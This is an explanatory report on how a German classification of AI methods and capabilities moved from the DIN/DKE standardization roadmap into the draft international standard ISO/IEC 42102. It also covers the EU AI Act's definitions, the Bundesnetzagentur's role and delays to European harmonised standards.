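In 2022, DIN and DKE wrote that people with practical AI experience were "very rarely represented" in the standards committees, which made it much harder to turn needs into standards. They had recruited just over two dozen experts by October of that year. By December 2024, DIN reported 346 recruits in connection with the second edition, but only 85 of them had joined standards committees. The others joined less formal groups, such as those that write specifications.

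Participation was also uneven. According to DIN's summary, 49 percent of contributors to the second edition came from companies, 9 percent from foundations and non-profit organisations, and 2 percent from trade unions and cooperatives. DIN and DKE conceded that standardization had neglected the relationship between people and technology, and they asked policymakers to help recruit experts on it. They had also called for public money so that small firms, scientists and civil society could take part. Yet DIN's December 2024 brochure lists a standard, specification or project for every one of the six recommendations except the one to consider humans as part of the system. For that one, it mentions only that an ergonomics committee is discussing the matter.

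## How did the work reach European and international standards bodies?

The German AI committee proposed the classification of AI systems to JTC 21, the European AI committee, and Holoyad set out the proposal in slides. No known source shows JTC 21 starting a project of its own in response. In 2023, the international committee SC 42 began work on a standard for describing AI methods and capabilities, with Holoyad as project leader. JTC 21 joined that project in 2024, and SC 42 put a complete draft to a vote in 2026.

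### The proposal to JTC 21

In the slides, which also reached ETSI's committee on testing methods (MTS) in 2022, Holoyad presents the classification as a basis for European AI regulation. Holoyad ties it to specific parts of the draft AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating. The classification would provide uniform terms for Annex I, which listed the techniques that counted as AI. Manufacturers could use the same terms in their technical documentation (Article 11), in the information they give to users (Article 13) and in the planned EU database of high-risk systems (Article 60).

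Holoyad also suggested the classification as a basis for product labels, conformity assessment and market surveillance (authorities' checks on products already on sale). If researchers found a flaw in one type of neural network, an authority could search the database for every system that used it. The slides contain no trial of these uses, and such a search would miss systems whose makers had classified them differently.

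The proposal excludes systems created to harm people, for example by monitoring or sorting them. This fits poorly with the AI Act, which regulates as high-risk much of the software that employers use to monitor staff and sort job applicants. The classification might still cover such software, since it is not necessarily created to harm anyone, but Holoyad gives no test for deciding whether it does.

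### The international project

There is no known record of JTC 21 making a decision on the proposal. Holoyad's own overview of the committee's work in January 2023 included no project on classification. *KI-Standardisierung auf nationaler und internationaler Ebene* (Höhndorf, 2023), presented that May, listed 17 projects, and none was on classification. But Höhndorf, the deputy chair of the German committee, also listed a German ad hoc group on a "criticality matrix and taxonomy", so German experts had not dropped the subject.

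An international project suited the work better anyway, because a general vocabulary for AI systems does not have to be European. Höhndorf explains that international standards take priority, and that the European bodies write their own only if no international standard exists or Europe has a particular need.

SC 42 met at DIN in Berlin in April 2023. Its members agreed there to hold a ballot on a project called "Taxonomy of AI system methods and capabilities", according to SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). A table from the Cabinet Office of Japan lists the project as ISO/IEC 42102, registered on 23 August 2023 and led by Taras Holoyad.

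The next record is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), from a meeting in Versailles that October. SC 42 reappointed "Taras Hoyland (Germany)", almost certainly a misspelling of Holoyad, as editor of ISO/IEC 42102. It also extended the project by nine months, over an objection from the United Kingdom, and set 30 April 2027 as the new publication date.

An editor prepares the drafts and incorporates comments, but the national members decide what the standard contains. The post is still a much more specific role than being listed as a Roadmap author. It was also part of a strong German presence. In late 2023, German experts led four of the six unfinished projects in SC 42's group on foundational standards, including those on impact assessment (Peter Deussen) and on bodies that certify AI management systems (Susanne Kuch).

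JTC 21 took up the project under the Vienna Agreement, which allows ISO and CEN to develop a single text together. *NWIP Taxonomy AI system methods and capabilities*, published for comment by the British standards body BSI, argues for a European version on the grounds that there is "basically no standard for specifying the capabilities of AI systems" apart from ISO/IEC 42102. CEN-CENELEC also noted in JTC 21's business plan that experts did not agree on how to conceptualise what AI systems do. According to DIN's *Framework for characterizing AI system methods and capabilities*, the European project began on 28 October 2024.

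The text became a draft international standard on 13 April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 42102* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute. ISO then opened a twelve-week ballot among its members. DIN (2026) invited public comments on the European version from 12 June to 12 August, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42102* (2026) set a deadline of 7 September for comments on the international version. ISO doesn't name the draft's editor, so Holoyad's reappointment in 2024 is the latest known record of his role.

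### What the draft kept and what it dropped

The table of contents that DIN (2026) published for the draft allows a comparison with the German proposal.

| | German proposal | Draft of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Problem solving, optimization, planning and decision-making; knowledge representation and reasoning; machine learning; hybrid learning | Conventional AI; symbolic AI; machine learning; hybrid AI |
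| Capabilities | Sense; process and understand; act; communicate | Processing of sensory stimuli, knowledge, action control and communication; emergent behaviour |
| Risk | Five classes, determined outside the scheme | No chapter on risk classes |

The two dimensions that describe the technology remain almost unchanged, but criticality is no longer part of the classification. BSI still mentions "context-dependent criticality levels", but only as something users could show alongside it.

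The draft also fills some gaps in the Roadmap's tables, with entries for self-supervised learning, multimodality and generative AI. A worked example classifies a humanoid robot that plays football. The robot must see the ball, choose a move, kick and coordinate with its teammates, so it uses all four original capability groups.

The new group, emergent behaviour, overlaps with conventional AI. Search, optimization, planning and decision-making are listed as capabilities in the new group and as methods under conventional AI. There is a reason to list planning twice, since a language model can plan a journey without necessarily using a classical planning method. But users will have to keep the two meanings apart, which is a drawback in a scheme meant mainly to give people a common vocabulary.

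SC 42 has since replaced "taxonomy" in the English title with "framework for characterizing", although the German title is still *Taxonomie*. ISO describes the contents as "descriptors". The new English wording suits a scheme with overlapping categories because a user can attach several descriptors to the same system, whereas "taxonomy" suggests that every system has one correct place.

No known source says that ISO/IEC 42102 grew out of the German proposal. BSI's text mentions neither Germany nor Holoyad. DIN's February 2024 brochure on the first edition doesn't mention the standard either, but this means little because the classification was not one of the Roadmap's numbered needs.

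The circumstantial evidence for a German origin is strong. Holoyad presented the proposal and then led the project, the titles are nearly the same, and BSI's list of uses repeats labelling, databases and technical documentation. The draft also uses the same four kinds of knowledge, from factual to metacognitive, as Schmid and colleagues' 2021 article, which is unusual for an AI standard and unlikely to be a coincidence.

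The work could also have passed between the committees through a group that SC 42 set up in autumn 2022 to consider JTC 21 projects for joint development. The ISO project therefore probably continues the German work, but it is unclear whether it came from the JTC 21 proposal or from a new proposal to SC 42.

### What the AI Act left for a classification by method

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI as software developed with one or more of the techniques listed in Annex I. The list covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical, search and optimization methods. Annex I was the part of the draft closest to the scheme, since these categories roughly match the scheme's families of methods, but legislators later dropped the list.

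In June 2023, Holoyad reported to ETSI's testing committee in *SR on AI* (2023) that both the Council and the Parliament wanted to remove the list. The Council still named machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches in its definition, while the Parliament named no technique.

The Act adopted in 2024 is closer to the Parliament's version. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Annex I now lists product-safety laws.

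The method can still affect whether a program counts as AI. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission excluded systems based on classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions by fixed rules. The Roadmap's scheme includes game-playing algorithms, so it covers some software that the Act does not.

However, Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Act* explains that a system's risk class depends on how people deploy it, so the method does not determine the class. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing whether people are creditworthy. A neural network that scores loan applicants is therefore high-risk, but a similar network that recommends films generally is not. This is compatible with the German proposal, which also took the risk class from outside its scheme.

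Only a way to describe systems remained. BSI argues that ISO/IEC 42102 could meet part of the transparency requirements, because the Act calls for information on a system's "capabilities and limitations". But BSI conflates two meanings of "capability". In the standard, a capability is a category, such as processing sensory stimuli. A hospital buying software to detect tumours needs to know how many tumours the software misses and for which patients it works badly, which the hospital can't learn from a category.

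A more promising use on BSI's list is to link test procedures to pairs of methods and capabilities. A laboratory could then look up one set of tests for neural networks that interpret images and another for rule-based programs that plan routes. Experts would still have to develop the tests, but the classification would show which pairs lacked them.

To become a harmonised standard, ISO/IEC 42102 would have to be published as a European standard and cited by the Commission in the Official Journal. The Commission seems unlikely to cite it, because the document mainly offers descriptors and guidance, and an authority can't check a product against guidance as it can against a requirement.

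### Holoyad's presentations to ETSI

Holoyad gave three presentations to ETSI's testing committee in 2023. Much of the content came from other people's work, credited in the slides, so the presentations are better evidence of the work Holoyad followed than of Holoyad's own.

The January presentation surveyed AI work in the standards bodies and ended with two ideas for the committee. One was to test AI in communications networks according to how it learns. An operator might use reinforcement learning to control transmission power and supervised learning to predict traffic, and these would need different tests. The other idea, taken from the 2023 book by Schmid, Hildesheim and Holoyad, was to apply criteria such as fairness and explainability at five levels, from the model and its data to the entire system. A tester could then tell whether unfair results came from the training data or from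 a later stage.

In June, Holoyad turned to the Commission's standardization request, the formal order for standards to support the AI Act. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the Commission issued it to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. The standards were due by 30 April 2025.

Holoyad had already relayed warnings about this timetable in his June slides, crediting a talk by Tatjana Evas at a JTC 21 meeting. The Europeans had joined the work on the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001 too late to align it with the Act's article on quality management. JTC 21 therefore planned to write its own standards wherever the international ones did not fit the Act, which would take longer than adopting existing texts.

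For the September meeting, Holoyad went through the ten topics of the request and listed gaps from JTC 21's work programme.

| Topic | Gaps listed in September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | A quality management system suited to the Act |
| Data governance and quality | Data quality and treatment of bias suited to the Act |
| Record keeping | None |
| Transparency | Transparency of AI systems suited to the Act |
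| Human oversight | None |
| Accuracy | Computer vision, classification, regression, recommendation and clustering; minimum levels |
| Robustness | Systems other than neural networks; taxonomies for language and vision; minimum levels |
| Cybersecurity | None |
| Quality management | None |
| Conformity assessment | Testing, competence of auditors, requirements for certification bodies, a framework suited to the Act |

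A topic with an empty entry could still be poorly covered. For human oversight, Holoyad could list only one document, a general draft on trustworthiness.

The robustness gap is one example of where a classification by method can help. The existing series on robustness, ISO/IEC 24029, covers neural networks, but a bank may score loan applicants with decision trees, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems still apply. Small errors in the data can also change a decision tree's output, so the bank needs a way to test for this.

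SC 42 later took up several of these subjects. *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) records that the committee registered a preliminary project on applying the neural-network methods to other AI algorithms. The committee also agreed to a ballot on a standard for measuring performance in classification, regression, clustering and recommendation, which closely matches the accuracy gap. That October it approved a joint group to develop a framework for conformity assessment schemes. Nothing connects these decisions to Holoyad's talk, which took its gaps from a programme that committee members already knew.

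### The delay to the European standards

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. DIN's *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of its IT standards committee, attributes the delay to major difficulties in reaching consensus. The committee reports better progress on three other standardization requests it was working on at the same time, which covered digital product passports, cybersecurity and data, so the generally slow pace of European standardization does not fully explain the delay.

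JTC 21 responded with a new delivery calendar, which it presented at a meeting in Copenhagen. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the calendar sets strict time limits for resolving comments. The dates remain subject to regular updates.

Some European AI standards exist, such as the European version of the risk-management guidance ISO/IEC 23894, but they are not harmonised standards for the Act. For quality management, JTC 21 chose to write its own text, prEN 18286, and opened it for public comment in October 2025. Until harmonised standards exist, companies have to justify their own technical solutions. The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate.

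In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by safety laws. Under the proposal, they would apply once standards and other support were available, but no later than December 2027 for the Annex III uses and August 2028 for the products. The Bundesnetzagentur's overview of the Act gives the original date of August 2027 for full application, but it is undated and may predate the proposal.

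### The Bundesnetzagentur's new role

Holoyad's employer, the Bundesnetzagentur, has moved from helping to write AI standards towards supervising the companies that use them. In July 2025, it opened an AI Service Desk that offers practical information on the Act, mainly for start-ups and small and medium-sized firms (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025). A month later, the German digital ministry presented a draft law that would make the agency the central AI supervisor. According to Bayern Innovativ's *Federal Network Agency to become AI watchdog* (2025), the agency's tasks would include market surveillance.

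In its undated overview of the AI Act, the Bundesnetzagentur says it "takes on key role in implementation of AI Act", but the main text describes this role as planned and the preparations as under way. The European AI Office, rather than the Bundesnetzagentur, oversees general-purpose models such as large language models.

The agency will have a direct interest in precise standards because its inspectors would have to respect the presumption of conformity. During drafting, its staff can point out requirements that would be impossible to check. The agency also helps write the rules it applies as a supervisor, although it is only one participant in a consensus-based process. No known source describes Holoyad as taking part in the supervision itself.
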